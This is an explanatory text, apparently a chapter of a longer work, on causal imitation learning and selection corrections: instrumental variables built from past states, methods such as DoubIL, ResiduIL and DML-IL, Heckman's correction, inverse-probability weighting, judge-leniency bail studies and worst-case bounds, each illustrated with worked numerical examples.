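The average recorded tilt is 3 degrees when s is 2, 0 when s is 0, and −3 when s is −2. Behaviour cloning therefore learns to tilt 1.5 degrees per metre, although the pilot tilts only 1 degree per metre. The learned slope is Cov(s, a)/Var(s) = 3/2, where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two variables vary together. In flight, the clone will overcorrect, because its policy already includes part of the stabiliser's correction and the stabiliser then adds its own.

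Neither more flights nor a test on held-out flights will fix this. The wrong slope has an average squared error of 0.5 on the log, compared with 1 for the pilot's real rule, so the wrong slope scores better on the test.

Grouping the rows by h instead of s gives the correct slope of 1. The position and the tilt both average 1 when h is 1, and −1 when h is −1. Gusts from the two sides are equally common in each group, so they cancel out. Between the groups, the position changes by 2 metres and the tilt by 2 degrees. The general formula for the slope of a straight-line relationship is Cov(h, a)/Cov(h, s), which here is 1/1.

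The calculation works because h meets the three conditions for an instrument:

1. Relevance: h changes the present position, s.
2. Independence: h is unrelated to the gust, u.
3. Exclusion: h affects the recorded tilt only through the present position.

### Using the past as the instrument

Economists often struggle to find an instrument, but here the drone's earlier position, which is already in its log, can serve as one. The drone reached that position before the gust began, so the gust can't have influenced it. If gusts are short, the earlier wind is also unrelated to the present gust. The earlier position affects where the drone is now, and if the pilot reacts only to the present position, it affects the pilot's actions in no other way.

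Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) built two training methods on this idea in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*. They agreed with Spencer and colleagues that nothing was hidden from the learner in de Haan's experiments, and studied disturbances that are hidden. In their model, each disturbance affects two consecutive actions. It changes the first, which changes the next state, and it also changes the action taken in that state. The state in which the first action was taken comes before the disturbance, so it can serve as the instrument.

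The first method, DoubIL, needs a simulator. It first clones the expert in the ordinary way, which gives a biased policy. It then starts the simulator from each recorded earlier state and lets the biased policy act, which produces a new present state without the gust that affected the recorded action. Finally, it trains a second policy to predict the recorded actions from the simulated states. If those states contain fresh random gusts, training has to compare each recorded action with the second policy's average output over many states simulated from the same earlier state. In the drone example, fitting a line to single simulated positions would give a slope of 0.5, because each position includes a gust that had no effect on the recorded tilt.

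ResiduIL, the other method, works from recordings alone. It trains the policy against an opponent that tries to predict the policy's error from the earlier state alone. With a slope of 1.5, the error in the drone example is a − 1.5s = −0.5h + 0.5u, and the opponent can predict part of it from h. With a slope of 1, the error is u, which h doesn't help predict. Training stops when the opponent can no longer predict any of the error.

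The researchers tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and an ant. At each step, they added new random noise to the expert's action, along with the noise from the previous step. Both methods came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did, and with enough demonstrations they almost matched the expert's performance on the two robots. Each result comes from four training runs. The researchers designed the noise to fit their assumptions, so the experiments show that the methods work when those assumptions hold, but not how often they do.

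Comparing the two policies also gives a rough test for hidden noise. At a position of 2 metres, the clone tilts the drone 3 degrees and the corrected policy tilts it 2. The difference of 1 degree is the average gust over the moments logged at that position. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds in general if both policies are accurate. But a bad instrument can also make the policies differ, so a difference doesn't prove that there was hidden noise.

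### Separating private information from noise

The 2022 methods treat everything hidden from the learner as noise to average away. This suits a drone learner, which should ignore the gust, but a learner that can't see brake lights should try to work out whether they are on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden factors that the expert can see from those that neither the expert nor the learner can see.

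Airline pricing is one example. An airline's experts set profit margins based on seasonal patterns and coming events, which are missing from the data. Changes in operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts don't know these costs when they set the margin. A learner should infer the season from recent records and ignore chance changes in cost.

Write c_t for what only the expert sees at time t, and u_t for the noise that neither sees. The recorded action is

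a_t = π_E(s_t, c_t) + u_t,

where π_E is the expert's policy and the noise averages zero. The method also assumes that disturbances k or more steps apart are independent. The number k is the noise horizon.

The learner can't copy π_E exactly, because it doesn't know c_t. The best it can do is to take the expert's average intended action given h_t, the whole recorded history up to the present state. Call this policy π(h_t). The older part of the history, h_(t−k), will do the job that h did for the drone. The derivation has four steps:

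1. Average the recorded action over all cases with the same history. This gives E[a_t | h_t] = π(h_t) + E[u_t | h_t]. Cloning learns the left-hand side. The last term isn't zero, because the same disturbance has already left traces in the recent history.
2. Now average both sides over all cases that share the same older history, h_(t−k). Since the older history is part of the full one, this gives E[a_t | h_(t−k)] = E[π(h_t) | h_(t−k)] + E[u_t | h_(t−k)].
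3. The present noise is independent of everything recorded up to k steps ago, and it averages zero, so the last term vanishes.
4. Moving everything to one side leaves E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0.

The policy's errors should average zero given only the older history, a requirement economists call a conditional moment restriction. The drone's slope of 1 meets this requirement, but the slope of 1.5 does not.

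More than one policy can satisfy the condition. For example, a policy could ignore everything since time t−k, including where the drone has gone, and output the average recorded action for the older history. Its errors would also average zero. The original version of ResiduIL avoids this problem because its policy takes only the current state as input. A policy that takes the whole history as input needs some further restriction.

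The training algorithm, DML-IL, has two stages. In the first, a network learns to take the history up to k steps ago and generate plausible continuations to the present. In the second, the policy learns to predict the expert's next action from these generated histories. As with DoubIL, training has to compare averages over many continuations, although the published pseudocode doesn't make this explicit. DML-IL also trains the two stages on separate parts of the data, a technique from statistics called double machine learning, which limits how much errors in the first stage affect the second. Under standard conditions, the policy's error then halves each time the amount of data quadruples.

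Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner's expected total reward can fall short of the expert's over T steps:

shortfall ≤ T²(cεν + 2δ).

The number ε measures how badly the policy violates the moment condition. The number ν measures how weak the instrument is, and equals the largest factor by which the policy's real error can exceed the error that the condition reveals. The constant c depends on the shape of the noise (it is 1/2 for a standard normal distribution). Finally, δ measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history.

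Suppose a run has 100 steps with at most one point of reward each, c is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and the history reveals everything. If ν is 2, the learner can lose at most 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 2 = 10 points. If ν is 20, the limit is 100 points, which is all the reward available. A δ of 0.01 would add 200 points. The limit grows with T², as the loss from plain cloning can, so for long runs the formula shows which quantities matter but seldom guarantees much. It guarantees nothing if the learner can choose the policy that ignores recent history, because ν is then infinite. The network in the experiments could choose that policy, since it received the older states along with the recent ones, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results and not from the formula.

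### The airline and the robots

The experiments used 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each to compare plain cloning, cloning with history, ResiduIL with the correct older state as its instrument, and DML-IL. In the airline simulation, the hidden season changed roughly every 30 steps. The researchers varied the noise horizon from 1 to 20 steps.

DML-IL came closest to the expert's actions and earned the highest reward. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but had no information about the season, so it could only act as if the season were average. Both kinds of cloning scored about as badly as a random policy, and their errors were many times larger than DML-IL's. Access to history didn't help the clone, because it couldn't separate the effects of the season from those of the noise.

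The noise in this simulation was very strong. Its effect on the price had a standard deviation of 1, while the expert's decisions ranged only from −1 to 1. With weaker noise, cloning would presumably have done better.

The other tests used three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: an ant, a half-cheetah and a hopper. Each robot had to match a target speed that changed during the run. The expert knew the target, but the recordings didn't include it. Noise also disturbed the robots' states and actions, as wind might. DML-IL earned the highest reward on all three robots. ResiduIL again removed noise but scored lower, and neither clone learned a useful policy.

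The robots' history was unusually informative because the researchers had rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that a learner could infer the target from past movement. Real recordings may contain no such clue. The training algorithm also mattered. The researchers tried two other published ways of solving the same moment condition, and both failed on the ant.

### What happens when the noise lasts

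If gusts last longer, the learner has to use an older position as the instrument, and an older position predicts the drone's current position less accurately if, for example, the drone loses a fifth of any displacement at each step. The sampling error of the instrument's estimate is inversely proportional to Cov(h, s), so the number of demonstrations needed for the same accuracy is proportional to 1/Cov(h, s)².

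| Steps back to a valid instrument | Share of the earlier displacement that remains | Demonstrations needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 × |
| 5 | 33% | 6 × |
| 10 | 11% | 56 × |
| 20 | 1% | about 4,800 × |

Statisticians call an instrument weak when it barely shifts the supposed cause. A weak instrument magnifies small violations of the independence condition. In the drone example, the estimated slope is 1 + Cov(h, u)/Cov(h, s). If Cov(h, u) is 0.05 and Cov(h, s) is 1, the estimate is 1.05, which is nearly right. If Cov(h, s) is only 0.1, the same violation gives an estimate of 1.5, which is no better than the estimate from cloning.

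The experiments follow this pattern. DML-IL's performance fell as the noise horizon grew, most visibly in the ant and half-cheetah tasks. In the airline simulation with a horizon of 20, it did little better than ResiduIL because records from 20 steps earlier gave very little information about the current season. Swamy and colleagues had already found the same weakening in a simple linear problem.

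A developer therefore wants the most recent history that is still valid, because older history wastes data and newer history brings the bias back. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of using history that is too recent by setting the true horizon to 10 and giving DML-IL a smaller number. On their reward scale, 1 matches an expert undisturbed by noise and 0 matches a random policy.

| Horizon given to DML-IL | Half-cheetah | Airline |
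|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The half-cheetah's score changed little with a moderate mistake, then fell by half between 6 and 5, while the airline's score declined steadily. The half-cheetah's scores had standard deviations of about 0.14 to 0.2 over most of this range, so the small differences at the top of its column mean little. A developer can't count on either pattern and won't normally know the true horizon.

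### Can data show that an instrument is valid?

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the horizon from the recordings. Their method tests past states as candidate instruments, starting with the state one step back and moving to older ones. For each candidate, it fits a policy whose errors average zero at every value of the candidate. It then checks whether the errors are completely independent of the candidate, including in their spread. The first candidate to pass is used as the instrument.

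The drone example shows why the spread of the errors matters. The present position, s, is not a valid instrument for itself, because it contains the gust. Using it anyway gives a fitted slope of 1.5 and errors of 0, −1, 1 and 0 in the four rows of the table. These errors average zero at every position, so checking the averages would not reveal the problem. But s fails because the spread of the errors depends on the position. They are always 0 when the drone is 2 metres out, and either 1 or −1 when it is on the line. The earlier position, h, passes because the errors it leaves are the gusts.

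If h and u follow normal distributions instead of coin tosses, the slope is still 1.5 and the error is still −0.5h + 0.5u, which has zero covariance with s. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the invalid candidate passes the test. Zeng and colleagues prove that when everything is linear and normally distributed, every past state passes, whether or not it is valid.

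For linear systems with some non-Gaussian noise, they prove that only valid candidates pass the test, given unlimited data. They extend this to non-linear systems by assuming that any wrong policy leaves errors that depend on the candidate, which comes close to assuming that the test works. Shao and colleagues are more cautious and say that data generally can't confirm an instrument's validity. They recommend choosing the horizon from knowledge of the task and using statistical tests only as indirect checks.

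With enough demonstrations, the test picked the right state more than 80% of the time in the simulated lander task and about 90% of the time for the simulated half-cheetah and ant robots. These simulations covered disturbances lasting three to seven steps and seven noise distributions. With too few demonstrations, a statistical test can fail to detect a real dependence, and since this method accepts the first candidate that passes, it would then stop too early.

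Zeng and colleagues also show why the choice of instrument matters. When each disturbance affected three actions in a row instead of two, the 2022 methods did much worse because the state one step back was no longer a valid instrument. Policies trained with the selected instrument beat both those methods and plain cloning. They expect their own method to do worse if the pattern of disturbance changes over time, such as when calm days alternate with stormy ones.

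### Medicine, strategy and text

These methods suit wind and costs because wind adds to a drone's movement, costs add to a price, and gusts die away. Their assumptions are harder to defend for most other records of expert work.

Medical decisions are often yes or no, so noise can't simply add to them. The numbers in the drone table can also describe patients, with s as the severity of a patient's recorded symptoms and u as the effect of a fever that nobody recorded. If the doctor treats a patient whenever s + u is above zero, the patients in the first and third rows get treatment and the other two don't. That is half the patients with h = 1 and half of those with h = −1, so the instrument gives a slope of zero, which wrongly suggests that the doctor ignores symptoms. A patient with a severity of 2 would always get treatment and one with a severity of −2 never would, whatever the fever.

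Swamy and colleagues give intensive care as one example of a suitable problem, with symptoms as the state and other illnesses as the noise. But Shao and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to healthcare, because hidden factors there rarely have simple additive effects. The worked example supports Shao and colleagues' more cautious view.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* proposes CausIL, a method for medicine that replaces the instrument with noisy measurements of the hidden condition, such as laboratory results. On partly simulated hospital data, it performed better than cloning when circumstances changed between training and use. But it assumes that earlier recorded states affect the doctor's decision only through the present state and the hidden condition, which may not hold if the doctor remembers how the patient looked yesterday.

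An expert's memory causes the same problem for instruments. If the drone's pilot also reacts to the earlier position h, so that a = s + 0.5h + u, the instrument gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. Experts in strategy nearly always use memory this way. A general or a chess player follows a plan made many moves ago, so old events directly influence the present move. The plan is usually hidden and lasts the whole game, so no earlier period is free of its influence.

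Text has all of these problems. A choice of word isn't a number, so noise can't be added to it. Each word also depends directly on the words before it. If we avoid that problem by treating all the preceding text as the present state, no separate history remains to act as the instrument. A writer's mood or purpose also tends to last throughout a text. Past words therefore look like a poor instrument for training language models on human writing.

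### The search for instruments in preference data

An instrument for human preferences would have to come from somewhere else, such as a chance difference in what people saw. There are very few examples, and the proposals so far are mostly untested.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes on a French website where people compare answers from two language models. Length, bold type and lists tend to occur together, and all three vary with the difficulty of the question. According to the study, its statistical controls can't separate these influences, and causal claims would need an experiment that randomises how answers are presented.

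Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument to estimate how much people value the quality of a response. A template would fix the format of an answer independently of its content. The paper doesn't test this proposal with an experiment, and the proposal seems to violate the exclusion condition. Suppose a template with bullet points makes answers slightly clearer and raises their share of votes from 50% to 56%. Readers may have rewarded the clarity, or they may just like bullet points. Because the template is assigned at random, the increase of six percentage points is an effect of the template, but the analyst can't tell how much of it came from quality.

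This difficulty applies to text in general. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts that differ in a chosen feature. They find that simple estimates of the feature's effect are badly biased, because a text contains much else besides the feature, and they propose a statistical correction. An instrument that works by changing the text faces the same problem, since any other changes it makes to the text can also influence readers.

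Some researchers train a network to produce an instrument. *Dual Causal Inference* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions about medical images, using training penalties to push the learned variable towards meeting the three conditions. A penalty can encourage relevance, which the network can measure, but it can't directly check independence from a confounder that nobody recorded. An instrument set by a coin toss is independent of the confounder without anyone having to measure it.

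Language models have one built-in source of chance, the random sampling of each word. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses it to study why AI agents fail. The researchers found 515 combinations of model and task in which the model succeeded on at least one of three runs and failed on at least one. Comparing those runs holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed. But random sampling still doesn't provide an instrument for any particular habit, because it can change everything the agent does in a run, and any of those changes could explain the result.

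Randomly assigning questions to people is more promising, because it would remove the confounding by users' own traits that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. If a company controls the assignment completely, it has an ordinary experiment and doesn't need an instrument. An instrument is useful when the company can only influence which questions people ask, for example by suggesting questions at random that users can ignore. For the suggestion to work as an instrument, it has to affect users' judgements only through the questions they ask.

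The order in which raters see comparisons could matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, and whether the distortions carry over into the trained model. If the cause is tiredness, it could last a whole session, so a rater's judgements from a few minutes earlier would be no better as an instrument than a drone's position in the middle of a long gust. Showing the comparisons in random order would at least stop tired raters from seeing one kind of answer more often than another.

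Language models may help researchers find instruments. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) has several model-based agents propose and criticise candidates, and tests whether they can rediscover accepted instruments and avoid discredited ones. It also notes that researchers sometimes challenge long-accepted instruments. An agent can suggest why a variable should be unrelated to a hidden confounder, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is true.

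## Selection corrections, chance assignment and bounds

An instrument can correct for a hidden confounder, but it can't recover cases missing from the record, such as deleted sales calls or patients whom no doctor tested. Economists and statisticians have other tools for those gaps. Most rely on an assumption about why the information is missing, and some give a range instead of a single answer.

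### Giving more weight to cases that rarely get recorded

Sometimes a developer knows how likely each kind of case was to enter the record. Inverse-probability weighting then counts each recorded case 1/p times, where p is that probability. The estimated success rate is

success rate = Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if case i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and both sums run over the recorded cases.

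In the earlier example of a supervisor who deleted failed calls, sellers offered a discount on about 1,060 calls and made 170 sales. The archive holds all 170 sales but only 330 of the 890 failures.

| Discounted calls | Made | Kept | Chance of being kept | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 170 | 170 | 100% | 1 | 170 |
| Failures | 890 | 330 | 37% | 2.7 | 890 |

Without weights, the archive gives a success rate of 170/500, or 34%. Weighting corrects this to 170/1,060, or 16%. To find the weights, the firm only needs to know how many calls its sellers made, which the phone system may have recorded.

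Small probabilities make the estimate unreliable. If the supervisor had kept a random 1% of the failures, about nine would remain, each with a weight of 100. Chance could easily leave six or twelve instead, and the estimate would then be 22% or 12%. If the supervisor had kept no failures at all, the formula would give 170/170, or 100%, because there would be no failures to weight.

The same method can estimate the effect of an action. In the example where large customers got most of the discounts, sellers offered discounts to 80% of large customers and 20% of small ones. Each discounted call to a large customer therefore counts 1.25 times, and each to a small customer five times. The 160 sales to large customers become 200 and the 10 to small customers become 50, so giving everyone a discount would produce 250 sales from 1,000 calls, which matches the earlier calculation.

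Rawat points out that when an AI system produced the record, the probability it gave each action serves as p. Human experts don't record these probabilities, so a developer has to infer them from the experts' behaviour. Even with exact probabilities, the estimate isn't causal if a hidden factor influenced both the action and the result.

In the medical test example, weighting doesn't correct the estimate because the doctor chose whom to test for a reason missing from the records. The doctor tested 200 of 1,000 patients with identical records. Based on the records, each patient had a 20% chance of being tested, so each result is counted five times. The 60 positive results become 300 out of 1,000, and the estimate stays at 30%, although the true rate is 10%.

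When experts all make the same decision about a type of case, the alternative also has a probability of zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail here for outcomes that only one decision reveals, even when no relevant information is hidden. If every doctor admits every pneumonia patient with asthma, the data contain no asthma patients who were sent home, so there are none to weight. The paper proposes using the experts' agreement to fill in some of the missing outcomes. For instance, a developer might label the asthma patients as high-risk because all the doctors admitted them. This would have prevented the mistake in the pneumonia study, but it would also preserve any mistake that all the doctors shared.

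### Heckman's correction for hidden reasons

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for data that are missing for reasons nobody recorded. A standard example is a study of how education affects wages. Only people with jobs have wages to report, and they may differ from everyone else in ways the data don't show.

The method uses two equations, one for entry into the data and one for the outcome:

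a case is recorded if γz + v > 0,

y = βx + u.

Here x stands for the features that affect the outcome y, and z for the features that affect entry. The terms v and u stand for everything else that affects entry and the outcome, respectively. If v and u are correlated, the recorded cases have unusual values of u, and an ordinary regression on them gives the wrong β.

Heckman assumed that v and u follow a joint normal distribution. If v has a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among recorded cases is

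E[y | x, z, recorded] = βx + ρσλ(γz), with λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c).

In this formula ρ is the correlation between v and u, σ is the standard deviation of u, φ is the height of the normal curve at c, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of c. The correction term λ, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is large for cases unlikely to be recorded. It equals 1.40 for a case with a 20% chance of being recorded and 0.35 for one with an 80% chance. The analyst estimates γ from all the cases, which requires knowing z for the unrecorded ones too, then calculates λ for each case and adds it to the outcome regression as an extra input.

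Suppose sellers choose which calls to upload and tend to choose the ones that went well. The true average order is $500 and ρσ is $50, but the firm knows neither figure. It picks half of its sellers at random and sends them a reminder after each call.

| | Calls uploaded | λ | Average order in the uploaded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 80% | 0.35 | $517.50 |
| No reminder | 20% | 1.40 | $570.00 |

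The averages differ by $52.50 and the values of λ by 1.05, so ρσ must be 52.50/1.05, or $50. Subtracting 0.35 × $50 from $517.50 gives the true average of $500.

The calculation depends on the reminder, which affects whether a call enters the data but can't affect the order, because the call is already over. If the firm had compared two offices with different upload rates, the $52.50 might reflect differences between the offices' customers.

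Analysts can run the correction without such a variable because λ, unlike βx, follows a curve, but that curve is nearly straight over much of its range. As the chance of being recorded rises from 16% to 50%, λ falls by 0.73 and differs from a straight line by only about 0.02. The answer then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the hidden influences follow a normal distribution.

### A test on search results

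Search engines learn from clicks, but people can click only on results they see. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted Heckman's correction to this problem and compared it with inverse-probability weighting.

The usual weighting method assumes that the chance that a user notices a result is (1/rank)^η, where η measures how strongly position matters. If η is 1, a click on the fifth result counts five times as much as a click on the first. The weighting corrects for results that users often overlook, but not for results below the cutoff, which nobody sees. Most systems discard those documents before training, but Heckman's method keeps them in the entry equation, where "recorded" means that the system showed the document.

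The researchers used Yahoo search data in which experts had judged how relevant each document was. They simulated the clicks, with none below a cutoff that they varied from 1 to 30 results. They therefore knew which relevant documents the users had missed.

| How strongly position affects clicks | Better method, smaller dataset | Better method, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (η = 0) | Heckman | Not tested |
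| Weakly (0.5) | Heckman | Heckman |
| Moderately (1) | Depends on the measure of ranking quality | Heckman |
| Strongly (1.5) | Weighting | Heckman |

Simulated mistaken clicks hurt the weighting method most. When 10% of clicks landed on irrelevant documents and users saw 15 results or fewer, it ranked documents worse than a method with no correction, plausibly because a mistaken click far down the list gets a large weight. Heckman's method was much less sensitive to these mistakes. On the larger dataset, a ranking that combined the two methods beat both.

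These results are weaker evidence for the correction than they appear. Ovaisi and colleagues included no variable that affected only whether a document was shown, so the method had to rely on the shape of λ. A ranking program had also chosen the documents using the same features the learner received, so there was little reason for hidden influences on display and relevance to be correlated, which is the problem the correction was designed to solve. The extra term may have helped in some other way, perhaps by acting as a rough measure of position. A search company could supply the missing variable by randomly changing how many results it shows.

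Clicks are a kind of preference data, so both tools have been tested on simulated human choices. Heckman's correction has only been proposed for demonstrations and for the comparisons used to train language models. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* compares seven methods, including several that adjust for recorded variables or use instruments, but none that uses Heckman's correction.

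### Judges who differ in leniency

When one expert's decisions leave outcomes unobserved, another expert's records sometimes include outcomes for similar cases. If a strict judge jails a defendant before trial and a more lenient judge releases similar people, the outcomes of those released show what might have happened if the strict judge had released the defendant.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to bail decisions in New York City. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk, using the outcomes of defendants whom judges had released. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

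The judges and the algorithm often disagreed. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. This alone doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they may have been willing to accept a high risk.

Comparing judges helps separate these explanations. Within a courthouse, the judge who hears a case is largely whoever is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which means they jailed 66 more people per 1,000 defendants. If the stricter judges had simply been less tolerant of risk, those 66 should have been the riskiest people whom the lenient judges released. All 66 could have come from the 12% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked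 riskiest, but only about 22 did.

Kleinberg and colleagues then let the algorithm choose whom to jail from among the people the lenient judges had released. The outcomes of all these people were known, so this step required no guesses about anyone in jail.

| Compared with the most lenient judges | Extra people jailed per 1,000 | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| The next most lenient judges | 66 | 9.9% |
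| The algorithm, jailing as many people | 66 | 20.1% |
| The algorithm, matching the judges' result | 28 | 9.9% |

The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers that the data don't show, because the algorithm starts from their decisions. The researchers tested for this and found evidence against it.

Their best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks every defendant. Failures to appear would fall by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population would fall by about 42% with no more failures. But the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, whose outcomes are therefore unknown, and even the most lenient judges jailed 17.1% of defendants. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. They report broadly similar results under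 fairly extreme assumptions about what the records leave out, but the figures are still less secure than the comparison between judges.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, then released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This model did much better than the judges it imitated. When a judge departed from the prediction, something missing from the data, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, must have influenced the decision. On average, these influences made the decisions worse. Hidden information helped the driver who could see brake lights, but a learner can also benefit from ignoring what influenced the expert.

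Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported similar results in a later study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Chance assignment can also correct a comparison between groups. Released defendants are not a representative sample of all defendants, so their records can't show directly whether judges treat equally risky people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the chance assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of all white defendants and of all Black defendants in New York. They concluded that the disparate impact of judges' decisions accounted for two-thirds of the gap in release rates, and differences in risk explained the rest.

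### Goals that the data leave out

An algorithm can look better than an expert because it optimizes for only one of the expert's goals. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 35% risk of missing court and jails a childless person with a 30% risk. If the data record only court appearances, this looks like a mistake, but the judge may have ranked the risks correctly and accepted the higher one to keep a family together.

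Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. They chose bail decisions partly because the law limits what judges may consider, then checked for other goals that might matter. Ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced every measured category of crime, including violent crime. With suitable constraints, the ranking could lower the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time.

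They warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing. A judge who sentences a convicted person may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of another crime. Better predictions of that risk wouldn't show that the judge chose the wrong sentence.

Sales records have a similar gap. A discount that doesn't affect today's order may persuade a customer to stay for another year. If the record ends with the sales call, a system trained to maximise sales will treat the discount as waste. Chance assignment can reveal missing outcomes only of a kind that someone recorded, so it can't show whether the discount served a goal that nobody measured, such as keeping the customer.

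The method could be useful for demonstrations wherever work goes to people by chance. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, chats went to whoever was free. A firm with a similar system could see what happens when less cautious staff handle the problems that cautious staff always pass to a specialist. It couldn't use the same comparison to measure the effect of a particular phrase, because staff who use the phrase more often probably differ in other ways.

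### Ranges instead of single answers

Even if nothing is known about the missing cases, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible overall success rates. Suppose a record covers 60% of cases and 90% of those succeeded, so recorded successes make up 54% of all cases. The overall success rate is then 54% if every missing case failed and 94% if every missing case succeeded. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range, because its width equals the 40% of cases that are missing.

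The same reasoning applies to actions. If an expert took action a in a share p(a) of cases, and a share r of those succeeded, then

p(a) × r ≤ p(success | do(a)) ≤ p(a) × r + 1 − p(a).

In the sales firm's record, sellers offered a discount on half the calls, and 34% of those ended in a sale. Between 17% and 67% of customers would buy if all of them got a discount, and between 8% and 58% would buy if none did. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the record alone whether discounts help or hurt sales. Ranges calculated this way for two actions are never enough to determine which works better.

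These ranges contain the true rates under three of the four explanations of the firm's record. In the fourth, a supervisor has deleted failed calls, and the true rate with a discount is 16%, just below the range. The formula allows for any hidden confounder but assumes that nobody removed calls from the record.

A modest assumption can narrow a range considerably. In the example of medical tests, 60 of 1,000 patients tested positive and 800 had no test, so the disease rate is between 6% and 86%. If the hospital assumes that doctors test the patients who are more likely to be ill, the rate among the untested is at most the 30% found among the tested. At most 240 of the 800 untested patients are then ill. Adding the 60 who tested positive gives at most 300 of 1,000, which lowers the upper limit to 30%. The true rate of 10% is within the new range of 6% to 30%.

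### Imitation that prepares for the worst case

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these ranges to imitation learning in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They asked whether a learner could guarantee results at least as good as the expert's in every world consistent with the demonstrations.

They proved that it can't if a hidden factor affects the expert's actions, the rewards and the situations that follow. In the worst case for the sales example, offering every customer a discount gives a 17% success rate, offering none gives 8%, and any mixture gives something in between. The sellers got 17% + 8%, or 25%, because in that case they knew which customers would respond to which approach. The learner always falls short because it can only get an average of the worst-case rates, while the expert gets their sum.

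The theorem concerns guarantees, not what usually happens. In the example where discounts have no effect, a learner that never offers one does as well as the sellers, but the firm can't be sure from the demonstrations that discounts have no effect.

Ruan and colleagues therefore studied two easier problems. In one, the hidden factor affects only the rewards. Their method for this case, CAIL-R, adapts generative adversarial imitation learning. It multiplies the learner's training signal for each action by how often the expert took that action in the same situation.

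Suppose an expert facing an obstacle brakes 90% of the time and swerves 10% of the time, and both always work when the expert chooses them. The worst-case success rates are then 90% for braking and 10% for swerving. In the worst case, a clone that copies the expert's proportions succeeds 82% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), while a learner that always brakes succeeds 90% of the time. Worst-case rates favour actions the expert used often, because the record contains their results for a larger share of occasions.

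In the other problem, the hidden factor affects only what happens next. The method for this case, CAIL-T, calculates the worst consequences consistent with the demonstrations and trains the learner against them.

Both methods have a guarantee that holds only if training finds a policy whose worst case is at least as good as the expert's result. In a long task, the learner can sometimes achieve this by reaching good situations more often than the expert did. In a task with a single decision, such as the braking example, it can't, because 90% is less than the expert's 100%.

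The researchers first trained imitators in 1,000 small random worlds where both rewards and consequences were confounded, and the imitators consistently did worse than the experts. In a driving simulation where only the expert knew whether the road was slippery, CAIL-R earned more reward than behaviour cloning or the standard adversarial method. CAIL-T did best in a simulation based on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. These experiments tested bounds on demonstrations, but in settings built to match the theory. The theory also assumes that the hidden factor is redrawn at every step, whereas a slippery road usually stays slippery for a while.

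### Two imperfect clues to a hidden condition

A range may be too wide to be useful, but records sometimes contain clues to a hidden condition, called proxies, that narrow the range to a single answer. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami propose CausIL, a method that combines two proxies: a noisy measurement, such as a laboratory result, and the patient's previous recorded state.

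The aim is to find p(a | do(s)), the probability that the expert would take action a if every patient had the recorded state s. CausIL then chooses the action with the highest probability. When the variables fall into a few categories, the formula is

p(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W).

A is the action, Z is the previous state and W is the noisy measurement. Each P is a table of probabilities estimated from the demonstrations, and the −1 marks the matrix inverse of the middle table.

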